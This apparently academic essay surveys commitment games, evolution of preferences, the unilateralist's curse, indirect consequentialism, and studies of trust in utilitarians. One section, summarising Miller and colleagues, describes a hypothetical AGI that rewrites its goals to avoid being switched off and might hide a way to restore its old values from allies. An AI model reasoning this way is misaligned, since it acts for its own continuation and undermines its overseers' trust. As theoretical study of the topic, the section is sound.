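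### Aims that others can see and the owner cannot take back

Suppose the first owner offers the bonus of 3 secretly. The rival expects an ordinary profit-maximiser, so it produces 4 instead of cutting its output in response to the bonus. The manager then produces (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5, the margin falls to 2.5, and the firm earns 13.75 instead of 16.

The contract must be binding as well as visible. Once the rival has settled on 3 units, the owner would like to cancel the bonus, because a profit-maximiser would then produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. A rival who expected this would not have cut back. The owner therefore gains only by giving up the power to do what will later look best. Schelling described such commitments as reducing some of one's own payoffs "visibly and irreversibly".

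Fershtman and Judd argue that both conditions are reasonable for firms. Owners seldom change managers' contracts, managers who compete repeatedly will probably work out one another's incentives, and each owner wants the incentives to be public. But they admit that if the owners know exactly what demand will be, delegation has another possible outcome, in which each orders the manager to produce 4 units whatever happens. A manager under such orders will not cut output in response to the rival, so the other owner does best by ordering 4 as well, and both earn 16. Owners who cannot predict demand have a reason to avoid fixed orders, since they want a manager who will respond to the market, and the rival's owner can exploit that flexibility.

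An agent sometimes does better if nobody can see what it has done. Under a secret ballot, nobody can profitably bribe or threaten voters, because they can't prove how they voted. An agent can also do worse if others know it cannot lie. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and only raid the fields if he is unsure. A defender who cannot lie will announce a strong castle, so even his silence reveals a weak one. If a raid does 10 units of damage and destruction does 100, he loses 50 on average, whereas a defender whom nobody believes loses only 10.

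### How misleading aims can survive evolution

The same advantage can arise without anyone choosing a delegate. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, working paper 2002, journal article 2007) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Each person acts on a utility function that may differ from what actually benefits them. People whose utility functions benefit them more become more common, either because they have more children or because others imitate them.

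Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every game, if people can see one another's aims, evolution does not favour people who want exactly what benefits them. For almost any way of distorting someone's aims, some amount of the distortion makes that person better off. The direction matters, though, and a little spite may help in a game where a little altruism would be harmful.

The two-firm example shows why small distortions are profitable. If a manager gets a bonus of 0.1 and the rival does not notice, he produces 4.05 units and his firm loses only 0.0025, because small deviations from the best output barely reduce profit. But if the rival notices, it cuts its output slightly and the manager's firm gains about 0.13, more than fifty times that loss.

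Heifetz and colleagues worked through a similar example in which people may overestimate the return on their own effort. Each person's real payoff is x(α − by − x), where x is their own effort, y is the other person's, α sets the scale and b measures how far each person's effort reduces the other's return. The population settles on an overestimate of

b²α/(4 + 2b − b²)

With α at 12 and b close to 1, this is about 2.4, the same as the bonus two competing owners would choose. Overconfidence survives because it discourages opponents, even though everyone would be better off without it. If b is negative, so that each person's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, overconfidence also survives, but both people gain from it.

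The advantage shrinks as aims become harder to see. With the same numbers, the overestimate falls to about 1.26 if people see each other's aims in half of their meetings, to 0.26 if they see them in a tenth, and to zero if they never see them. Pretending to have an aim is no substitute for having it if pretending takes no effort, because others will ignore it. But if faking takes effort, as when someone tries to suppress a blush, appearances can still be informative. In that version of the model, people become overconfident and appear even more overconfident than they are.

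Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, evolution favours people who behave as if they wanted only their own material payoff. They also found that a very small chance of seeing another person's preferences perfectly can upset an otherwise stable outcome. For example, a population might be stuck with a poor convention that nobody can profitably abandon alone. A new type could follow the convention with strangers but switch to a better one whenever two of its members recognised each other. Even if this seldom happened, the type would have a slight advantage.

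Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, found that this depends on how much people learn about each other's aims when they get a signal. If they learn almost nothing, every strict Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which each person would lose by changing their choice alone) remains stable, however often they receive the signal. A rare but certain signal can therefore matter more than frequent vague ones.

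These models mostly pair people at random. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), people choose their partners, and an outcome is stable only if no two people could both do better by pairing up with each other. Neither selfish preferences nor efficient ones, which aim at the best joint result, always prevail in evolution under these conditions. The theorem about almost every game assumes that aims are visible, so it gives little reason to expect distorted aims among strangers who meet once and learn nothing about each other.

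### An agent that becomes its own delegate

An agent that can rewrite its utility function can make its future self the delegate instead of appointing someone else. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an artificial general intelligence that starts out as a paperclip maximiser. It would like to promise its programmers that it will consider their welfare, but they can see it will have no reason to keep its word once it is powerful. It expects to make more paperclips if it shares their aims than if they switch it off, so it changes its utility function to weight paperclips and the programmers' wishes equally.

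The agent should make such a change if it expects to do better by its present values. Miller and colleagues add that the agent must usually care how others treat it, and others must usually be able to see at least part of its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would keep its original goal. Omohundro and Bostrom's general reason for preserving goals therefore has an exception wherever other agents' reactions matter enough. This exception covers the agents Everitt and colleagues mention, which value honouring contracts for its own sake.

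A good reputation can sometimes make others trust an agent without any change in its values. But an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation, since it could break a promise and then make itself trustworthy for the next partner, so others will rely less on its reputation. If they know that it could make itself honest and has chosen not to, they may even suspect that it plans to cheat.

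An agent can also gain in bargaining by changing its own values. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents are like this, they will get nothing, which is a harsher version of what happens when both owners delegate.

In the most peculiar example from Miller and colleagues, an agent expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It makes itself detest green paperclips and lets the enemies find out. They then make as many green paperclips as they can, which distresses the agent's future self but satisfies its original goal.

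A series of sensible changes to an agent's values can lead to a terrible outcome. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser might form an alliance, each changing its utility function to give half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because they calculate that cooperating will produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change looked like an improvement by the values it held at the time.

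The agent could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that was worse by its original values. But this would make it a less reliable ally, because the thumbtack maximiser would have to worry about changes that serve paperclips at the expense of thumbtacks. Allies will also suspect that the agent has hidden a mechanism to restore its old values later. The agent may suspect this too, and may spend resources searching its own code for the mechanism.

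Miller and colleagues extend the argument to many equally advanced agents that compete for barely enough resources to survive. If agents that give more weight to being good partners get more resources, each has to give up more of its original goal to keep pace, until almost none of that goal is left. The agents could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but each would be tempted to cheat. The conclusion depends on strong assumptions, including that falling slightly behind is fatal. The case for smaller changes requires only that others have some way to check that the change is real and lasting, though this is the hardest condition to meet.

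### Perfect allies who fail to coordinate

Agents who want exactly the same outcome can still fail to reach it, because shared values alone don't determine what each should do. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post about the book, describes two people who have parachuted separately into unknown mountains and need to meet. Each has a map and a radio and knows their own position but not the other's. If the radios fail and the map shows ten equally good meeting places, they have a one in ten chance of choosing the same one at random.

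A difference in their preferences could help them meet. If both know that one of them is terrified of heights, and only one of the ten places is in a valley, they will probably meet there. As with the sales-loving manager, a visible quirk makes behaviour easier to predict, but here it doesn't set anyone against anyone else.

People with the same aims can also get stuck with an arrangement they all dislike. Suppose that two research groups share data in an old format, which is worth 5 to their common project. If both switched to a new format, it would be worth 10, but if only one switched, they could not read each other's files and would get nothing. A group does better to switch only if it thinks the chance that the other will switch is more than one in three. If both think the chance is lower, they can stay with the old format forever.

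The solution is a signal that everyone follows. Schelling gives the example of a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing the cars. He has no authority, but drivers obey him even when he makes them wait, because they still get through sooner than they would without him. Similarly, a majority who want to do everything an hour earlier will find this almost impossible to organise unless they get the clocks changed. A group of like-minded agents may therefore gain more from an accepted way of making decisions than from another like-minded member.

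### The unilateralist's curse

More allies can be harmful even when each needs no help from the others. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can launch a project alone. Each estimates the project's value and launches it if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic member therefore determines whether the project is launched, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic.

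Take a project whose true value is −1, and suppose that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent launches the project only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that an agent holds back is therefore 84.1%, and the chance that at least one of n agents launches the project is

1 − 0.841ⁿ

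This probability is 16% with one agent, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The expected loss grows from 0.16 to 0.82, even though no agent is selfish and all have equally good judgement. In such a case, adding another ally has negative value, even before counting the resources needed to support them.

Extra agents help when a project is good. If a project is worth +1, a single agent launches it 84% of the time, while five agents almost always do. But if good and bad projects of this size are equally common, one agent achieves an average of 0.34 per project, and so do two. Five achieve only 0.21 and ten achieve 0.09, because the extra bad launches outweigh the gain from missing fewer good projects.

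The physicist Joseph Rotblat may have been in this position. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. Other scientists were doing similar experiments and may also have kept quiet. When war broke out, Rotblat told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and his disclosure helped start Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak, but they consider the introduction of rabbits to Australia a clearer mistake. Many people could have released rabbits there, and only one landowner, Thomas Austin, needed to do so, in 1859.

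The opposite problem arises when any member can stop a project. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. If a project worth +1 needs the approval of all five agents, and each independently has an 84% chance of approving it, the chance that all five approve is only 42%.

### Pooling, voting and deferring

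Groups can avoid the curse by changing how they decide. If five agents pool their estimates and act on the average, their errors partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.45. They can also hold a majority vote or let one member decide for everyone. With the same assumptions about errors, the chances of launching each project are as follows.

| Rule for five agents | Project worth −1 | Project worth +1 |
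|---|---|---|
| Anyone may launch it | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

When the agents pool estimates or vote, each additional pair of allies improves the group's decisions. Deferring to one member ignores what the others know but still removes the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of letting the tallest person decide to show that even an arbitrary rule can work. In practice, they prefer that people defer to existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone.

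Agents who cannot communicate can still be more cautious. An agent's decision to launch makes a difference only if nobody else would have launched, so the agent should ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true values of projects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, four agents should each act only on estimates above 1. This threshold cuts the chance of launching a project worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. Alternatively, each agent can try to predict how the group would vote and act on that prediction.

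Each of these remedies has difficulties. Pooling information may be dangerous if the disputed project is to publish that information. People may also disagree about who should vote. Suppose that five countries can cool the climate by releasing particles into the air, and one of them wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other four might reasonably exclude it. People may also disagree about whether to include the millions who would be affected by the project but could never carry it out themselves. Biologists, however, agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They settled on guidelines the following year at a conference in Asilomar, California.

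The historical record may be evidence against such caution. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks and dissidents have often made progress against the wishes of their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American documents about the Vietnam War, though presumably few of the people who could have leaked them would have voted for him to do it. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that the historical record does not support the argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have deferred so much to authority that a bias towards acting alone was a useful corrective.

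In the example, mavericks who act independently do better than a majority vote only if more than about 95% of the projects are good. If nine projects in ten are worth +1 and the rest −1, five agents acting independently achieve an average of 0.84 per project, compared with 0.74 for one agent alone and 0.87 for a majority vote. This comparison assumes that the voters' errors are independent, but Ellsberg's colleagues may well have shared the same loyalties and the same fear of prosecution, and a vote repeats any mistake that most voters make.

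## Why a consequentialist may want others to follow a different morality

An ally may share any or all of a consequentialist's aim, belief that consequentialism is true, and habit of working out the consequences before acting. Agents often have one of these without the others. A nurse who wants her patients to suffer less may never have heard of consequentialism, and may follow the ward's rules without asking what each of them achieves. A paperclip maximiser works out the consequences of its actions but has a different aim.

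The argument for favouring allies applies directly only to the aim. An agent has a reason to spread the belief or the habit if they help bring about the outcomes it values, but sometimes they hinder those outcomes. The owners who hired managers with different aims gained because a rival changed its behaviour in response. Even when no rival would respond, people who share an aim may achieve more of it by thinking about something else.

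### Rules and calculation

Suppose an agent needs someone to handle 1,000 promises she has made. Breaking 20 of them would do 5 units more good than keeping them, and breaking any of the other 980 would do 5 units of harm. The two candidates, Hugh and Iris, both want the best results, but Hugh keeps every promise while Iris judges each case on its merits. Iris correctly breaks all 20 exceptions, which gains 100 units, but she also wrongly breaks 5% of the others. Breaking those 49 promises does 245 units of harm, so her results are 145 units worse than Hugh's.

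Iris does better than Hugh only if she misjudges fewer than 20 of the 980 ordinary cases, or about 2%. The rarer the real exceptions are, the more accurate she has to be. The comparison favours her because it leaves out the time she spends deliberating and the people who would refuse to make agreements with her.

In practice, mistakes of this kind tend to favour what the agent already wants to do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit pointed out that people who want to do something can easily deceive themselves about its effects. Someone who wants another person dead will find it easy to believe that the death would be for the best. He concluded that outcomes would be better if people were strongly disposed not to kill unless they believed that killing would make things very much better. He thought the same was true, to a lesser extent, of deception and coercion.

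Robert Adams applied this kind of reasoning to motives in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976). His example is Jack, an art lover who visits Chartres cathedral for the first time. Jack is so absorbed that he stays too long, misses his dinner and has to drive after dark, which he hates. He would have produced slightly more well-being by leaving earlier. But to leave at the right moment, he would have had to care more about maximising well-being than about the cathedral, and then he would have enjoyed the visit much less. According to motive utilitarianism, one pattern of motives is better than another if more well-being results from people having it. Jack's love of art may pass this test even though it sometimes leads him to do less than the best he could.

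Peter Railton described a person who might combine such motives with a consequentialist outlook. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), he separated a theory about which acts are right from a method of deciding what to do. This person, whom he called a sophisticated consequentialist, is committed to living in the way that has the best results but does not insist on deciding by calculation. Railton compared this to a competitive tennis player who wins more often when he stops thinking about winning.

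Railton's main example is Juan, who lives in a different city from his wife, Linda. She sounds depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her, although the fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepted that the trip might be wrong by consequentialist standards. But Juan might still have the character a consequentialist ought to have, if he and others would be worse off overall without that kind of devotion. Juan is a sophisticated consequentialist, and not just a devoted husband, because he would try to change his way of life if he came to think it was indefensible.

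In ordinary times, Juan and a devoted husband with no interest in moral theory are equally good allies, because they do the same things. Juan's commitment makes a difference only when circumstances change, for example if a famine made his usual habits far more harmful to others. Whether this makes him a better ally depends on how often he would be right to reconsider. If he tends to find reasons to change whenever his marriage becomes tiresome, the consequentialist should prefer the other man.

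### Too many do-gooders

Parfit considered what would happen if everyone were a pure do-gooder, someone who always tries to make the outcome best. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to do one's work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, because they would spend most of their time trying to improve the world. Their disposition might therefore make the outcome worse, even if each of their acts was the best available.

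He illustrated this with a woman called Clare, who can either benefit her child or give a much greater benefit to a stranger. She chooses her child out of love, although as a consequentialist she believes that this is wrong. Suppose that the child gains 2 units, the stranger would have gained 10, and Clare faces five such choices over the years. Her partiality then reduces the total benefit by 40 units. If her love adds 100 units to her own life and the child's, she would make things worse by 60 if she turned herself into a pure do-gooder. If every parent in her position did the same, each family would suffer this loss.

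Clare would do better still if her love switched off whenever strangers needed help more, but Parfit thought that people could not fine-tune their motives in this way. He called her choice "blameless wrongdoing", because she acts wrongly from a motive that it would be wrong for her to lose. This defence is harder to make when the stakes are higher. If Clare saved her child's life and let several strangers die, it might have been better if she had never loved the child. She could still say that she had no reason to expect such a choice, and that nobody can stop loving a child quickly enough to save the strangers.

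A theory is indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well. By contrast, in the definition Adams (1989) quotes, a theory is directly self-defeating for a group if everyone follows it successfully and each person's aims are achieved less well as a result. People with a common aim can avoid direct self-defeat, as the two parents did when they both aimed at what was best for the children, but their theory can still be indirectly self-defeating.

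Parfit argued that this would not show consequentialism to be false. If pure do-gooders make the outcome worse, consequentialism implies that people should not make themselves pure do-gooders, which is the right advice by the theory's own standards. He believed that a world of pure do-gooders would probably be worse, but he treated this as a factual question and did not try to prove it. He also thought that most people probably could not become pure do-gooders. In that case too, a consequentialist should want people to have the best motives they can have.

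A consequentialist could still want a few people to be pure do-gooders. Parfit observed in January 1983 that most people would go on loving their families and pursuing their other strong desires whatever he did, and that one person could fairly easily prevent a great deal of suffering. It might therefore be best for him to avoid close ties and become a pure do-gooder.

Both claims can be true in a simple model. Suppose that each of the 100 people in a town would lose 10 units of happiness by becoming a pure do-gooder. The first to do so relieves 30 units of suffering, and each one after that relieves half a unit less, until there is nothing left to relieve. The best number of do-gooders is 40, which makes the town 410 units better off than having none. If all 100 convert, they relieve 915 units of suffering but lose 1,000 units of happiness, leaving the town 85 units worse off than having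 none. A consequentialist in this town should encourage the first few volunteers and discourage the fiftieth, even though they all have the same aim.

The fiftieth person may be relieved, but the first few can fairly ask why they should be the ones to give up most of what makes life enjoyable. Parfit described a less demanding theory, collective consequentialism, under which people should have the motives and give the amounts that would be best if everyone did the same. Under the ordinary theory, a rich person who knows that others will give little ought to give away more than nine-tenths of their income, whereas under the collective theory half or a quarter might be enough. But some versions of the collective theory require people to ignore what others will actually do, which Parfit warned could be disastrous.

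### Keeping the theory to a few

If widespread belief in consequentialism would do harm, a consequentialist may have a reason not to teach it. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, accepted this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought people need not always act from a desire for the general happiness, since they may promote it better by acting from other motives. He also thought some exceptions to ordinary moral rules might be right only if hardly anyone knew about them, because other people might copy the exceptions where they did not apply, or lose respect for the rules.

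It could therefore be right to do in private what it would be wrong to recommend in public. Sidgwick added that a utilitarian might reasonably hope that most people would reject some utilitarian conclusions, or even not use the system at all, because its calculations are so complicated and uncertain that most people would get them wrong. He saw that, by the same reasoning, utilitarians should keep the doctrine of secrecy itself fairly secret, but he published it in a book that he revised through several editions. He thought a society of enlightened utilitarians would not need this concealment.

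Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. A small group knows what really justifies the rules, while everyone else follows them for reasons that the group regards as mistaken. Williams objected that such an arrangement would need manipulation or political restriction to last, and that the rulers could not openly justify it to the people they ruled. He found a similar division within individuals who try to be both theorist and loyal friend. A man will find it hard to feel loyal to a friend while regarding his loyalty as merely a useful device.

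Defenders of Sidgwick, including Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), answer that the truth of a moral theory does not depend on the effects of publicising it. An economist may correctly believe that a bank is fragile but keep quiet because saying so would cause a run on it, and her silence does not make the belief false. Similarly, consequentialism could be true even if the world would go better with fewer consequentialists in it.

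This reply protects the theory, but it doesn't make the secrecy acceptable to the people it deceives. The consequentialist can only answer that the harm to them counts too, along with the damage if they find out. Suppose a secret policy does 20 units of good, but its discovery would do 200 units of harm. The policy is worth adopting only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If each person who knows the secret has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, five people can keep it with a 9.6% risk, but a sixth raises the risk to 11.4%. Sidgwick's argument may work for a few discreet exceptions, but it gives much weaker support to a ruling class with a hidden morality, because many more people would have to keep the secret.

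Juan, Railton's sophisticated consequentialist, avoids most of the problem because he does not need to hide his beliefs from Linda, although she might not like hearing them. Williams's point about the divided mind still applies to him. How much it matters depends on whether people can keep a commitment in the background for years without forgetting it or letting it spoil what they love, which philosophers cannot settle by argument alone.

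### Whom people trust

A consequentialist may also prefer allies who don't calculate consequences, or at least don't appear to, because other people may distrust those who do, and an ally nobody trusts will find it hard to get anything done. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman observed that nobody can fully trust someone who takes a consequentialist position, because that person might decide to break a rule when dealing with them.

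Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested this with American volunteers recruited online. Most of them read about the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers is to push a large stranger into its path. They then learned that another person either would push, because it is better to save five lives than one, or would refuse, because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Psychologists call the refusal deontological, after theories in which some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences.

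In most of the experiments, the volunteers then played a trust game. They had up to 30 cents and could send any part of it to the other person. The experimenters multiplied the amount sent, and the other person could return any part of the total, so the amount sent is a measure of trust. In the version with real money, 144 volunteers each met only one kind of person. They sent 59% of their money to those who refused to push and 40% to those who would push, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). About three-quarters said they would rather play with someone who refused.

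Everett and colleagues then varied the dilemma. In the trapdoor case, Adam flips a switch to drop the stranger onto the track without touching him. In the switch case, he diverts the trolley onto another track, where it kills one worker. In the soldier's case, an officer can stab a trapped comrade who is begging not to be left for the enemy to torture to death.

| Dilemma | Volunteers | Sent to those who reject the killing | Sent to those who accept it | d |
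|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17, not significant |
| Soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

A larger experiment with 740 people again found more trust in those who refused to push, though the effect was smaller (d = 0.31). It found no significant difference in the switch case. The volunteers seem to have distrusted people who were willing to use somebody's body to save others, rather than everyone who counted lives. When a further 454 people read about a soldier who clearly asked either to be killed or to be spared, they sent more to partners who respected his wishes. Among those partners, the reason given made no significant difference.

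Being willing to sacrifice someone is only part of utilitarianism. In *Impartial Beneficence*, Everett describes radically impartial concern for others' well-being as its altruistic core, and criticises earlier research for ignoring it. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) studied both parts in four experiments with 2,086 people. In their impartiality dilemmas, a woman chooses between helping one relative and a larger number of strangers, such as by paying for her grandson's car repairs or giving the money to a vaccination charity.

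How people judged someone impartial depended on the relationship. In the largest experiment, which had 953 participants, people thought that someone who favoured the strangers would make a worse friend (d = 0.50) and a worse spouse (d = 0.54), but a slightly better political leader (d = 0.26). The advantage as a leader disappeared in the two later experiments. In the trust game, participants in the largest experiment sent almost exactly as much to someone who favoured the strangers as to someone who favoured the relative, about 18.5 cents out of 30. In the sacrificial dilemmas, they sent 20.1 cents to those who rejected the killing and 17.2 to those who accepted it (d = 0.23). This difference came from a dilemma about testing vaccines on lab assistants. The footbridge dilemma produced no clear effect this time, perhaps because regular survey-takers had seen it too often.

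These results are about impartiality as much as consequentialism. Decision theory defines consequentialism more loosely, so a grandmother who ranks her grandson's happiness above a stranger's is acting as a consequentialist when she pays for his car. If people want friends who care about them in particular, a consequentialist has a reason to promote allies with some partial aims, whether or not those allies pursue their aims as consequentialists.

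Everett, Colombatto and a large international team (2021) asked whether the same difference affects trust in leaders. They analysed data from 23,929 participants in 22 countries, recruited during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three dilemmas concerned sacrifice, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Two concerned impartial help, such as whether to keep medicine for one's own country or send it where it would do the most good. On a seven-point trust scale, leaders who took the utilitarian side in the sacrificial dilemmas averaged 3.35, compared with 4.95 for those who did not. In the impartiality dilemmas, participants trusted utilitarian leaders more, with an average of 4.51 compared with 3.98.

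The participants also voted for a leader who would control a donation to UNICEF and could keep some of it. The estimated probability of voting for the utilitarian was 21% after a sacrificial dilemma and 50% after an impartiality dilemma. So voters penalised leaders who accepted sacrifice but did not reward impartial leaders, even though they rated the impartial leaders as more trustworthy. The voting result is less secure than the ratings because nearly half the participants failed the comprehension check for the voting task, and a second planned analysis did not reach the required level of significance.

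### Trusting people who agree

FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the 2016 work, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and classes it as successful. The more serious challenge came later, in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* by Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023). Participants played trust games with partners who had answered versions of a dilemma about poisonous gas in a military hospital. The study recruited 1,400 people and analysed the answers of 930, excluding the rest mostly for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing. The main finding was the same when the analysis included everyone.

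Participants placed more trust in partners who agreed with them. Those who favoured the utilitarian answer gave utilitarian partners about 2.7 more of their ten credits than they gave deontological ones, while those who favoured the deontological answer gave utilitarian partners about 1.5 fewer. Most participants favoured the utilitarian answer, so utilitarians received more trust overall. Details such as the number of patients at risk mattered much less.

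In 2016, Everett and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it, because participants who would push the stranger usually showed no preference for others who would. Bostyn and colleagues reply that agreement did matter in the later sacrificial experiments, and for the footbridge in their own pilot study. Their main experiment used variations on a single dilemma, so it doesn't show that agreement explains everything, but it casts doubt on a general rule that people trust deontologists more. An agent choosing allies for their reputation would have to know which dilemmas those allies are likely to face in public, and what the local majority thinks about those dilemmas.

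Distrust could make an ally significantly less useful. In one of the 2018 experiments, participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. They cooperated with 73% of partners who had rejected a sacrifice and 57% of those who had accepted one. If these rates held throughout an ally's career, and the ally could achieve nothing without a partner, someone known to accept sacrifices would have to achieve 28% more in each partnership to be as useful as someone known to reject them. This disadvantage would not apply to an ally who works alone or among people who share the same view.

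Everett and colleagues stress that they measured how trustworthy people seem, not how trustworthy they are. In the prisoner's dilemma, 77% of participants who gave consequentialist answers cooperated, compared with 64% of the others, but the difference was not significant after the analysis controlled for the partner and the dilemma. Part of the gap arose because non-consequentialists cooperated less with partners they distrusted. However, these were single games between strangers, and people who take duties seriously may be more reliable towards friends and family.

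A person's answer to an imaginary dilemma is also weak evidence of what they would do. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* notes that people may be bad at predicting how they will judge and react in the heat of the moment. The answer also doesn't show whether it came from the person's aims, beliefs or habits. A consequentialist might refuse to push the stranger because she doubts that his body would stop a trolley, or because she has trained herself never to consider killing. Someone who cares nothing for the five workers might say "push" because it sounds clever. An agent looking for allies would learn more from whether people have kept their promises and what they have given up for others.

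## Population models of which values last

An agent who cares what happens in two hundred years has to rely on whoever comes after today's allies, because those allies will be dead by then. Values spread when the people who hold them have more children, win more converts or gain more wealth, and population models describe how each group's share changes as a result. An agent has less need to protect the people who share its values if those values tend to take over anyway, but it may have to act soon if they tend to die out.

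### Why selection might favour patience

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that competition rewards patience rather than selfishness. Like Omohundro and Bostrom, he starts from the idea that survival and resources are useful to anyone who cares about the far future, whatever they want from it. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first would be foolish to start making people happy at once while the second expanded unchecked. She should gather resources as he does, or join with others to stop him, and spend her share on happy people later. As long as both are expanding, they behave alike, so selection favours neither.

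Christiano gave two reasons why most creatures care mainly about themselves and their families. The first is that animals, including humans, seldom plan backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives with nearby effects, so the creatures that multiply are those with a direct drive to do what leads to multiplying. He saw something similar in organisations. One that values growth for its own sake expands more easily than one that wants growth only as a means.

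The second reason is that humans can't copy their values accurately. A perfect consequentialist would want descendants who share its values. Even someone who values freedom of choice would want their children to value it too, because otherwise that value might not outlast them. But humans can extend their influence only through what Christiano called "very lossy copies", and each generation starts with a new set of values. Charitable foundations have the same problem, because the staff they hire gradually shift them back towards the values of the people available for hire.

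A group that has more children than others can still decline as a share of the population if too few of those children keep its values. Suppose that members of a small group have 1.5 times as many children as everyone else, that a fraction r of those children keep the group's values, and that nobody joins from outside. The group's share grows only if 1.5r is greater than 1, so more than two-thirds of the children must keep its values. If 60% do, the group's share falls. Whether real families pass on their values at a higher rate than this has to be measured.

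Christiano thought that machine intelligence might remove both distortions, because one generation could then directly determine the values of the next. The people with the most influence over the future would be those who cared most about it. Patient investors would end up richer, people who cared about the future might have more children to influence it, and people who cared about the government of the next century would work on that instead of this year's victories.

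Suppose two groups of investors both earn 5% a year, but the impatient group spends 4% of its wealth each year and the patient group spends 1%. Their fortunes grow by about 1% and 4% a year. If the patient group starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it has 16% after a century and 78% after two. The calculation is the same whatever the patient group wants the money for, so a philanthropist and a miser who save at the same rate end up equally rich.

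Christiano's hopeful conclusion therefore also depends on a claim about what patient people want, which is the least supported step in his argument. He guessed that people's wishes for the far future are mostly altruistic once their near-term interests are set aside. He thought that a world shaped by a mixture of everyone's long-term wishes might be ten times worse, by his own standards, than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

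A reader pointed out that the argument also requires humans to soon build agents that reason consistently about consequences and whose values do not drift. Humans must give those agents altruistic values, and the agents must be able to compete with agents built in other ways. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought the chance of handling this well was above 50% but below 90%.

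In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) doubts that ideal consequentialists are possible, because no physical computer could work through all the interacting effects that a realistic utility function would have to cover. On this view, living things pursue survival because natural selection built the drive into them, not because they have worked out that it serves their other goals. But the argument about patience requires only rough planning, which people already do when they save and invest for distant purposes.

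### Spreading first and spending later

Christiano's patient altruist must eventually spend her resources to make anyone happy. Once she does, rivals who are still reinvesting will outgrow her. Carl Shulman had suggested an answer to this problem in 2012, in an argument about colonising space. Assadi credits it in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* as the earliest argument of its kind.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations. One wants to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as it can. The first can spread at nearly full speed and start creating those lives once it has reached the most distant galaxies within range. Until then, its main disadvantage is that its probes have to carry instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that this might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would put them a hundredth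 of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

Shulman's argument works only if the race to colonise space ends. In unlimited space, even a tiny handicap would eventually decide the outcome, but the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the handicap has limited time to take effect. Shulman also assumed that error-correcting codes would preserve the probes' instructions far better than biological reproduction preserves genes.

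Hanson agreed that a civilisation could do this if it began with a large part of the frontier, but thought it would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

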